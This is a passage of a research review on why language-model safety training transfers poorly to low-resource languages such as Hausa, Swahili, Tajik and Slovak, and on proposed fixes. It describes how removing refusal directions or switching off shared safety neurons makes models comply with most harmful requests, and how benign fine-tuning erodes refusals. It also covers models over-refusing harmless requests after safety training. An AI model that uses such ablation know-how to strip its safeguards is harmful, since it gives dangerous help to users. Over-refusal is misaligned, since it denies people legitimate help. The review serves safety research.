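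This result seems to reverse for the 8B model, which gave fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages. But after English-only training, it often stopped answering in the user's language. Only 47% of its replies to prompts in the lower-resource languages were in the right language, and only 23% for Slovak. A refusal in another language still withholds the harmful content, but a Slovak speaker may be unable to read the refusal. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language, so its results are better evidence on transfer.

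Safety training can transfer poorly even to a language with plenty of text. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only with English-and-Italian supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Most of the models were less safe in Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse, while bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods, such as changing the prompt. A shortage of Italian text is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may be the models' small size or the training method, since DPO on English alone left Llama 3.1 8B with only 2.9% harmful answers in Italian in the RefusEU experiment.

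### Scarce text, distance, translation and tokenisation

If the pre-training explanation is right, safety training will work less well in languages with less pre-training data, even when the safety training examples are good. Most results so far fit this, but they also fit other explanations, because low-resource languages tend to differ from English in several ways at once.

Safety training in English may transfer better to some languages because they are closer to English in grammar, vocabulary and script. Li and colleagues found the largest falls in toxicity in Romance and Germanic languages, which fits this explanation, but those languages also have plenty of text. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text of the 17 languages in mGPT's pre-training, even though Czech uses the Latin script and both Czech and Hindi are Indo-European, like English.

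The Slavic languages in RefusEU allow a better comparison. Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian all use the Latin script and are about equally distant from English, but each has less web text than the one before it. After English-only training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests in Polish, 3.2% in Czech, 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, so distance from English can't explain the fourfold difference. Lithuanian (8.2%) and Latvian (7.5%) weaken the pattern somewhat, since they have lower rates than Slovak despite having less text. This may partly be because the model gave fewer harmful answers in these two languages to begin with.

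Ivanova's results are also evidence against distance from English as the main cause. Tajik is Indo-European, like English, and Bashkir is Turkic, yet her model refused slightly less often in Tajik. Distance may matter more between languages other than English. In RefusEU, the 8B model trained only on Slovak gave fewer harmful answers in closely related Czech (4.6%) than in any other language, including Slovak.

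Poor translation is a serious alternative explanation for Shen and colleagues' results, because they machine-translated both their training data and their test prompts. If translation blurred the difference between good and bad answers, the reward model would have performed no better than chance, however much Hausa it had been trained on. Dang and colleagues suspected that translated data explained the weak results of earlier multilingual preference training. They had one model write answers directly in each language and translated a second model's answers from English. Their reward model rated the translated answer worse 91% of the time. They did not train a version on translated answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much translation harms training.

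English training data still worked better in RefusEU, where models wrote the requests and answers directly in each language, so translation is not the whole problem. With the same number of examples, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers in Latvian was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. About half the replies were in Latvian in both cases, so the switch to other languages does not explain the difference.

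The Latvian training data may still have been of lower quality. A researcher who checked 100 examples per language judged only 63 of the supposedly harmful Latvian answers to be dangerous, compared with 93 of the English ones. But the figure for French was also 63, and when tested in English, the French-trained model gave harmful answers only 1.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the Latvian-trained model. The researcher checked machine translations into English, so the check could have missed awkward wording in the Latvian. Even so, data quality alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

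Tokenisation is the least tested of the four explanations. A model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. The tokeniser, the program that splits the text, is usually built from mostly high-resource languages, so it can break a Burmese or Amharic word into many fragments that carry little meaning. If this explanation is right, transfer should differ between two languages with equal amounts of text when one splits into more fragments, and a better tokeniser should improve transfer without any new text. None of these experiments changes the tokeniser while keeping the text the same.

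*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama-2-Chat was less safe in English than Vicuna, an assistant built on the first Llama model, but safer in other languages. The paper attributes the greater safety in other languages to Llama-2-Chat's stronger underlying model. However, the two assistants also had different safety training, so the comparison only weakly supports the pre-training explanation.

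Scarce pre-training text explains more of these results than any other proposed cause. Poor translation quality probably also contributed in the study by Shen and colleagues. The evidence would be much stronger if someone pre-trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of text in a language such as Hausa, then gave them the same safety training.

### Losing safety while learning a language

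The obvious response to scarcity is to train an existing model further on the language. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found in *Tongue-Tied* that this fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training even when all the data are harmless. If the new examples contain no refusals, the loss does not reward the model for keeping the refusals it learned earlier.

The effect varies greatly between models and languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, including Irish, Hindi and Tagalog. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But after training in languages other than English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, so an English safety test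 could have made it look safer. In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance fell after training in most languages, possibly because the training had damaged the model. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably track the changes in safety.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. When the researchers replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean figure still rose to about 18%. Refusals in Swahili, which was never in the fine-tuning data, fell by 9.3 points, although the guard model flagged hardly any more Swahili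 answers than before.

The guard overestimated the increase in unsafe answers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the guard's 14.1 for the same training run. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after training, which suggests that it was partly reacting to a change in style.

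A team adapting a model to Hausa or Korean should test it before and after training on harmful and harmless requests in every language its users write in, and have native speakers read a sample of the answers. Adding refusals to the training data can also help. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of each of 47 refusals that the original model had written. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers, but the model refused more harmless requests.

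## Whether models recognise harm in a low-resource language but fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Hausa, it may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. Refusal counts don't distinguish these cases. Fixing the first requires teaching the model more about Hausa, but the second only requires getting it to act on what it has already learned. Since 2025, several groups have examined models' activations to tell which failure occurs, and their conclusions conflict.

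Most studies score requests along the harmfulness direction. If harmful and harmless requests in Hausa get clearly different scores, the model has some information about which are harmful. It may not use that information when it responds, so researchers also test whether changing the direction changes whether the model refuses.

### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from one language affects refusals in others. They translated English requests into 13 languages with Google Translate and called the result PolyRefuse. When they removed a direction computed from English alone, refusals fell sharply in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Each removal pushed compliance close to or above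 90% in all the languages they call safety-aligned, meaning those in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction increased refusals.

Refusals in German and Thai therefore seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English. Adding the English direction had less effect in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. It cut Gemma-2-9B's compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages.

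If languages share a direction, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English scored highest in all three models they measured.

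The Yoruba results fit this explanation badly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba groups score well because they are compact, even though they lie close together. A well-placed threshold can still separate such groups, so the models may have a usable signal in Yoruba that is too small to trigger a refusal.

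Their method also makes it harder to separate recognising harm from refusing. Before computing each direction, they dropped harmful requests for which the model's likely first words did not look like a refusal. The harmful requests used to compute each direction were therefore ones the model was already inclined to refuse.

### Languages with less text than Yoruba

Ivanova repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, although this alone doesn't show that it recognises harm in those languages. Adding enough of the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and she did not report how often that happened.

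Directions computed from the low-resource languages themselves gave mixed results. The model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so removing a direction could not raise compliance much further. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. A score of 1 means removing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means it changed nothing. The Belarusian direction scored 0.93 in English and 0.94 in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English and −1.30 in Bashkir, where removing it made the model refuse more often.

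Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions from languages in which the model refuses fairly reliably also work in other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals anywhere. This slightly understates the effect of the Tajik direction. Removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (a $\Delta$ of 0.63), so it must overlap with whatever produces refusals there. These results fit a weak or noisy direction better than a missing one. The noise may come partly from the method, since there were very few Tajik requests that the model leaned towards refusing.

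The result also depends on which layer is examined. Ivanova extracted her directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. But the Bashkir direction lined up best with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A study that looked only at layer 30 could conclude that the signal was absent when it was in another layer.

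### Separable requests with lower scores

Aziz and colleagues make the strongest case that models recognise harm but fail to act on it. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages together, then picked the layer in each model where removing it reduced refusals most. Removing it at that layer cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

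They then used the direction to score requests in all 23 languages and calculated the AUC for each language, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most languages were above 0.85. Even the lowest AUCs in low-resource languages were far above 0.5, and some of these came from languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

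Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, which could explain the missing refusals. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and harmful requests average 6.4 in English and 4 in Burmese, while harmless ones average 1.4 in both. The scores could still separate harmful from harmless requests in Burmese, but most of the harmful ones would score below 5, and the model would answer them. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues found that adding the direction restored refusals, and that low-resource languages needed more of it.

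Low scores do not explain every failure. As a possible repair, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations and strengthened the direction whenever the classifier labelled a request harmful. The models still answered some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these requests. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them, but strengthening the direction did not make the model refuse. Qwen's results were most extreme in Amharic. The classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests were correctly labelled and Qwen still did not refuse them.

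Some of these cases may reflect poor language ability rather than a failure to act on recognised harm. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. In Dahir's Somali test, Qwen2.5-7B gave unclear replies to 71 of 100 harmful requests. If it struggles as much in Amharic, many of the 52.1% may be cases where it could not write a coherent reply. Counting the garbled replies in each language would help to settle this.

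### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Most of the requests come from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations to make literal prompts, then rewrote these as localised prompts.

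Their main measure asks how far harmful requests in another language move along the English direction, compared with harmful requests in English:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the average activation for harmful English requests minus the average for safe ones, and $r_\ell$ is the same difference in language $\ell$. Neither difference is scaled to unit length, so the measure reflects their size as well as their direction. A result of 100% means the gap between harmful and safe requests in language $\ell$, measured along the English direction, is as large as in English. A negative result means harmful requests score lower along that direction than safe ones on average.

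For literal Swahili prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the retained component is 4.7303 / 17.3232, or 27.3%. The table gives all the results at layer 16, with literal prompts before the slash and localised prompts after it.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
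| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Every value is below 10% except for Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a representation of harm that all languages share.

A low retained component can mean that the difference between harmful and safe requests is small, or that it points in a different direction from the English one. The measure separates into two factors, the cosine of the angle between the two differences and their relative length. For literal prompts, the differences in the four African languages are still 28% to 60% as long as the English one. Except for Swahili in Llama, the cosines all lie between −0.15 and 0.15, so the differences are nearly at right angles to the English one. Most of the loss therefore comes from the angle. On average, the models do separate these harmful and safe prompts, but mostly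 in a different direction from English.

### A weak signal can still separate requests

A retained component below 10% looks incompatible with an AUC above 0.85, but both can be true. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $m_H$ and $m_N$, then:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_H - m_N}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Suppose the averages differ by 10 in English but by only 1 in Twi, which makes the retained component 10%. If the standard deviation in Twi is 0.5, the AUC is $\Phi(1.41)$, or about 0.92, so a harmful request would still outscore a harmless one about 92% of the time.

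The result depends on how much the scores vary within each group. With a standard deviation of 5, the same gap would give an AUC of only 0.56. The retained component uses averages alone, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

The low silhouette scores Ivanova reports, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, are also compatible with good separation. A silhouette score uses distances across all the dimensions of an activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm. With the same gap of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, adding 100 irrelevant dimensions that vary just as much lowers the silhouette score to about 0.01, but the AUC along the harmfulness direction is still 0.92.

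This arithmetic cannot explain the negative retained components, because the formula gives an AUC below 0.5 when harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic. The retained component for literal prompts is negative in every combination except Llama in Swahili, yet the AUC is well above chance in all four. The two studies' methods must therefore differ in some way.

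### Layers, source languages and safe prompts

| Study | Direction from | Layer | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One language at a time | Chosen by effect on refusals | Same English set, translated |
| Ivanova | One language at a time | 30 in Qwen2.5-14B | Same English set, translated |
| Aziz and colleagues | Ten languages together | 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma, 10 in Llama | Same English set, translated |
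| Oppong and colleagues | English | 16 in every model | From separate datasets |

The choice of layer might explain part of the conflict over Llama, where one team used layer 10 and the other layer 16. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. The features that best predicted harmful or safe replies were mostly in late layers, but languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers. The amount of sharing also varied between models. Measurements of how much two languages share can therefore differ a lot between layers. Layer choice is unlikely to explain the conflict over Qwen, though, since the teams used adjacent layers, 15 and 16.

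Pooling ten languages probably helped too, because it averages out features specific to English. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and about equally in Llama. But the English direction still works well in many languages, so the difference between the two directions seems too small to explain the gap between a high AUC and a negative retained component.

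The safe prompts are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took their English safe prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their Twi safe prompts from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and those for the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. Their harmful requests came from Do-Not-Answer and, for Twi, also from a small set of community-sourced English prompts. Subtracting the safe average from the harmful average therefore captures harm plus any difference in topic, length and style between the two sets of sources, and this added difference varies by language.

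For example, suppose harm shifts activations by 1 along the same axis in English and Twi, while the mismatch between sources shifts them by 3 along a second axis in English and by 3 along a third axis in Twi. The two differences are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), so the retained component is only 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages. If the mismatches pointed in partly opposite directions, the retained component could be negative.

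Mismatched prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the same Swahili prompts gave 27.3% in Llama, −1.1% in Qwen and −7.4% in Mistral. The models' tokenisers also break Amharic into many fragments, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this probably distorts the activations before any safety processing begins. They describe their evidence as correlational.

The unmatched prompts in the other study probably make languages look too different, but PolyRefuse's translated prompts probably have the opposite effect. PolyRefuse's harmful requests also differ in topic and phrasing from its harmless ones, which come from Alpaca, and translation carries those differences into every language. A model could therefore produce a high AUC in Swahili by recognising only that one request concerns weapons and another concerns recipes.

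### Literal and localised prompts

Oppong and colleagues also compared the harmful-minus-safe differences for literal and localised prompts within each language. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.95 to 0.996, which they took as a sign that the two versions have closely aligned meanings.

Some of this similarity is probably due to how the differences are calculated. Both come from subtracting the same safe average, so anything that distinguishes the safe prompts from all the harmful ones appears in both. Suppose this shared part has length 5, and the literal and localised prompts each add a part of length 1, at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The differences are then (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Their cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96, which is within the published range even though the added parts have no similarity to each other.

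Some of the similarity is surely real, because the prompts in a pair can be nearly identical. One published Swahili pair differs only in the word for "fake", which is *bandia* in the literal version and *feki*, borrowed from English, in the localised one. To measure the rest, researchers would need localised harmless prompts to subtract from the localised harmful ones, and literal harmless prompts to subtract from the literal ones.

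Localising the prompts had a small and inconsistent effect on the signal along the English direction. Localised prompts retained less of this signal than literal ones in Hausa and Twi in all three models, but more in Amharic in Qwen. This gives little support to the idea that local idiom is the main reason the signal is weak, since the literal prompts had already lost most of it.

Other results in the study don't match the retained components well. An English-trained classifier classified Swahili requests in Mistral as unsafe with fairly high confidence, even though the retained component was negative. Hausa had some of the weakest retained components, but the probability of a standard refusal phrase, averaged across models, was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages.

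Even Oppong and colleagues' example of a model understanding a harmful request but not refusing it is uncertain. They describe a Swahili reply from Mistral as clear evidence that the model understood the request and complied, but the observation printed beside the reply records only "limited understanding". If Mistral only vaguely understood the request, its failure to refuse may be a comprehension failure.

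### Harm, or words that sound harmful

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates two sets of prompts. Whether this counts as recognising harm depends on how hard the sets are to tell apart. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it. But on an independent set, they flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, because they had partly learned to react to alarming words.

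*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B and applied them unchanged to other languages. With hard negatives, meaning harmless prompts that are difficult to distinguish from harmful ones, the probes performed worse in languages with fewer resources. This is direct evidence that the recognition of harm itself gets worse in these languages, at least for difficult cases.

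Tests on other prompts suggest that Aziz and colleagues' classifiers learned more than the quirks of a single dataset. Their best Gemma classifier reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests) when native speakers had translated the harmful requests. It reached 90% on Indonesian prompts that native speakers had written or edited. But the harmless prompts still came from the easy Alpaca set. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where requests contain fewer obviously dangerous words.

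Results from better-matched prompts support a shared representation of harmfulness in Sarvam-30B, a model built for several Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested the model with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions in the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 with the English one but were shorter, with lengths between 22 and 25 compared with 37.4. Multiplying the cosine by the relative length gives a retained component of 53% to 60%, several times higher than in most of the LoDNA results.

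In this model, recognising harm and refusing seem to be largely separate steps. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it grew much larger in the late layers. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction throughout the model's reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The model evidently had a signal that could produce selective refusals but did not normally make full use of it.

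Kompella and Mahajan also found a possible reason for the failure to refuse. Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 specialised parts, called experts. English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two by the last layer. The step that turns recognised harm into a refusal may therefore vary more by language than recognition does.

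These results may not carry over to a general-purpose model responding in Twi or Tajik. Sarvam-30B was trained unusually well in Indian languages, and it writes out its reasoning before it replies, mostly in English script even when the request is in Tamil. It may have partly translated the problem into English before deciding how to respond.

The evidence suggests that models often retain a rough signal of harm in low-resource languages, so many failures to refuse don't come from a complete lack of recognition. But the signal is weaker than in English, and the test with hard negatives suggests that it is also less precise. Aziz and colleagues test most directly whether recognition is completely absent, and they are right to conclude that it isn't. Their paper's title goes further by calling these failures "not representation failures", and results from easy harmless prompts cannot support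 that claim.

### Neurons that several languages share

Other researchers look for individual neurons that affect refusals in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define a shared safety neuron as one that matters for harmful requests, but not for ordinary ones, in both English and another language. They searched the attention parts of each layer, which move information between words, and found that these neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total. Models tended to be less safe in languages that shared fewer safety neurons with English.

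In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how much more strongly each responded to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. They did this separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, rather than using English as the reference point, and kept only the neurons near the top in all six languages. These made up 0.12% of the neurons they analysed in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B, all in the feed-forward parts of the layers.

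Both teams switched off the shared neurons to test whether they had a causal role. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to the harmful requests in MultiJail, a multilingual safety test.

| Study and model | No change | Random neurons off | Shared neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
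| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |

The effect was much larger for the neurons that all six languages shared. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons, around four times as many, raised the rates only slightly further, to 76.8% and 76.4%. Xie and colleagues also took the shared neurons' average state during English and Chinese refusals and added it while the model handled requests in other languages, which reduced unsafe answers.

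This is good evidence that refusals in different languages rely on some of the same parts of a model. But the comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks, because the researchers matched those neurons by number and location and not by how active they were. Switching off highly active neurons probably disrupts a model more, whatever their function.

The choice of languages is also a limitation, because even Bengali, which has the least text of the six languages in the second study, has about twelve times Swahili's share of the web. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found only moderate overlap between languages' safety neurons in a Qwen vision-language model. High-resource languages had more safety neurons in layers 25 to 35, but the counts were similar in the early layers. That pattern would fit a failure in later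 processing, but neuron counts cannot show whether the missing neurons help to recognise harm or to refuse.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The best place to start is with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili and Amharic, where the results conflict. Native speakers would write pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and most of their words. Each pair would come in English and in literal and localised versions. The speakers would also check whether each model can restate the requests correctly, so researchers could analyse comprehension failures separately.

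Researchers would then score every request at every layer, using both the English and the pooled direction, and report the AUC alongside the retained component. This would show whether the negative values remain when the harmless prompts match. To test whether the score affects refusal, they would raise each Swahili or Amharic request's score to that of its English counterpart, without changing the rest of the activation, and record which requests the model refuses. Oppong and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention on activations.

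If the model can restate the requests but the AUC is close to 0.5 at every layer and in both directions, it probably fails to recognise the harm. If the AUC is high and matching the model's scores to the English ones restores refusals only for harmful requests, the model recognises the harm but the signal is too weak. If the model still writes coherent answers to harmful requests when its scores match the English ones, the later steps that turn recognition into a refusal are failing.

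## Methods for extending safety behaviour to more languages

Researchers have tried to extend refusals to more languages by changing the training data, the training objective, the trained model's weights, or the activations while the model runs. Others leave the model unchanged and screen requests with a separate guard model. Most of these methods reduce harmful answers in at least some low-resource languages. But few of the studies emphasise how often the modified model refuses harmless requests, so it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones better rather than refusing more of both.

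### Better training data

The most direct approach is to train the model on safety examples in many languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) started with 2,500 harmful English requests and used a language model to produce versions of them in 44 languages. Many of the requests also have a harmless version that changes only the words that made them harmful. For example, a request for help forging a passport might become one for help renewing it. They fine-tuned several small models on a mix of refusals, real answers and general instruction data, then applied DPO to the fine-tuned models' own answers.

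On a separate test in 60 languages, fine-tuning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 15.9% to 1.7%, but raised its refusals of matching harmless prompts from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then reduced these refusals to 5.3%, while harmful answers rose slightly to 2.0%. Languages absent from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. Olmo-3-7B did less well, giving far fewer harmful answers after training but refusing 19.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.7%.

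Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. The loss of general ability is more clearly a problem. Llama's score on a school maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its general knowledge score fell by over eight points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data was partly responsible. If so, better data might avoid much of the loss.

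A weaker model can also be trained to imitate a stronger model's refusals, a method called distillation. Lemofouet and colleagues review a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and others (not the team that studied shared safety neurons) distilled refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini into open multilingual models. Training on unfiltered refusals made the models less safe, raising the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because the models learned the wrong behaviour from ambiguous, borderline refusals. Removing those refusals reduced the damage.

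The review also covers a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations of preference data worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. For a language with few reviewers, checking a small dataset carefully may therefore be a better use of their time than collecting a large one.

### Training requests to look alike across languages

Good answers in Pashto or Kurdish are much harder to obtain than translated requests. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, therefore use answers only in English. They add a second loss to ordinary preference training, which falls as a request and its translations produce more similar activations. For each request, the method works as follows:

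1. The model reads the request in English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish.
2. A small linear map, trained along with the model, converts the last token's activation in each language into a new list of numbers. The method scales each list to length one.
3. These lists become the columns of a matrix. Its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$, measure how strongly the columns line up along each of several perpendicular directions.
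4. The loss falls as the first singular value grows relative to the others, which happens when all the columns lie along one line.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1^{(n)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\sigma_j^{(n)}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests in a training batch, $m$ is the number of languages, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss favours the first singular value. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the usual loss on English answers, and $\lambda$ weights the consistency loss.

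If two languages' columns have a cosine similarity of $c$ (zero or more), the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. With $\tau = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the singular values are 1.10 and 0.89, and the loss is 0.60. If $c$ rises to 0.98, they become 1.41 and 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.25.

Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 requests and tested on 180 others. DPO on English alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe replies in Swahili from 6% to 7%. Adding the consistency loss raised it to 93%, and to at least 91% in every language. In five languages absent from the training data, including Javanese and Thai, the method reduced unsafe replies on MultiJail from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% for DPO alone.

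The Swahili result on the first test probably overstates the gain in safety. Before training, GPT-4o rated 94% of Qwen's Swahili replies as failures on that test, but it judged only 31% unsafe on MultiJail, where it could also label a reply invalid. Many of the failures on the first test were therefore probably garbled replies. Training still cut unsafe Swahili replies on MultiJail from 31% to 0.6%.

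Any loss of general knowledge was small and varied between models. Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. A version that directly maximised the similarity between every pair of languages made Qwen slightly safer but lowered its score further, to 45.9%.

The main results do not include how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, which is especially important to measure for this method. The consistency loss pulls translations of the same request together but does not keep different requests apart, and the preference data contains only requests with a safe and an unsafe answer. A model could therefore reduce both losses partly by treating Pashto requests in general as harmful. The knowledge scores show that the trained models can still tell multiple-choice questions apart, but a model could do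 well on those questions and still refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to clean a knife.

### Matching the preference for safe answers

*MPO* also uses English as the standard for other languages, but it compares answers instead of requests. Its central quantity is the reward gap, which measures how much more probable the model finds a safe answer $y_w$ than an unsafe answer $y_l$:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

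Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer, $|y_w|$ or $|y_l|$, matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token in the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times ($e^{1.58}$) as probable as one in the unsafe answer in English, but only about 1.05 times ($e^{0.05}$) as probable in Swahili.

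Training moves the gap in each target language $t$ towards the gap in the dominant language $d$, usually English:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^{t} - \text{RG}^{d}\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h^{d} - h^{d}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right]$$

A frozen copy of the model supplies $\text{RG}^d$, so the training target stays fixed. The number $\beta$ scales the target language's gap. The second term keeps the model's English activations, $h^d$, close to those of the frozen copy, $h^d_{\text{ref}}$, which limits damage to the model's other abilities.

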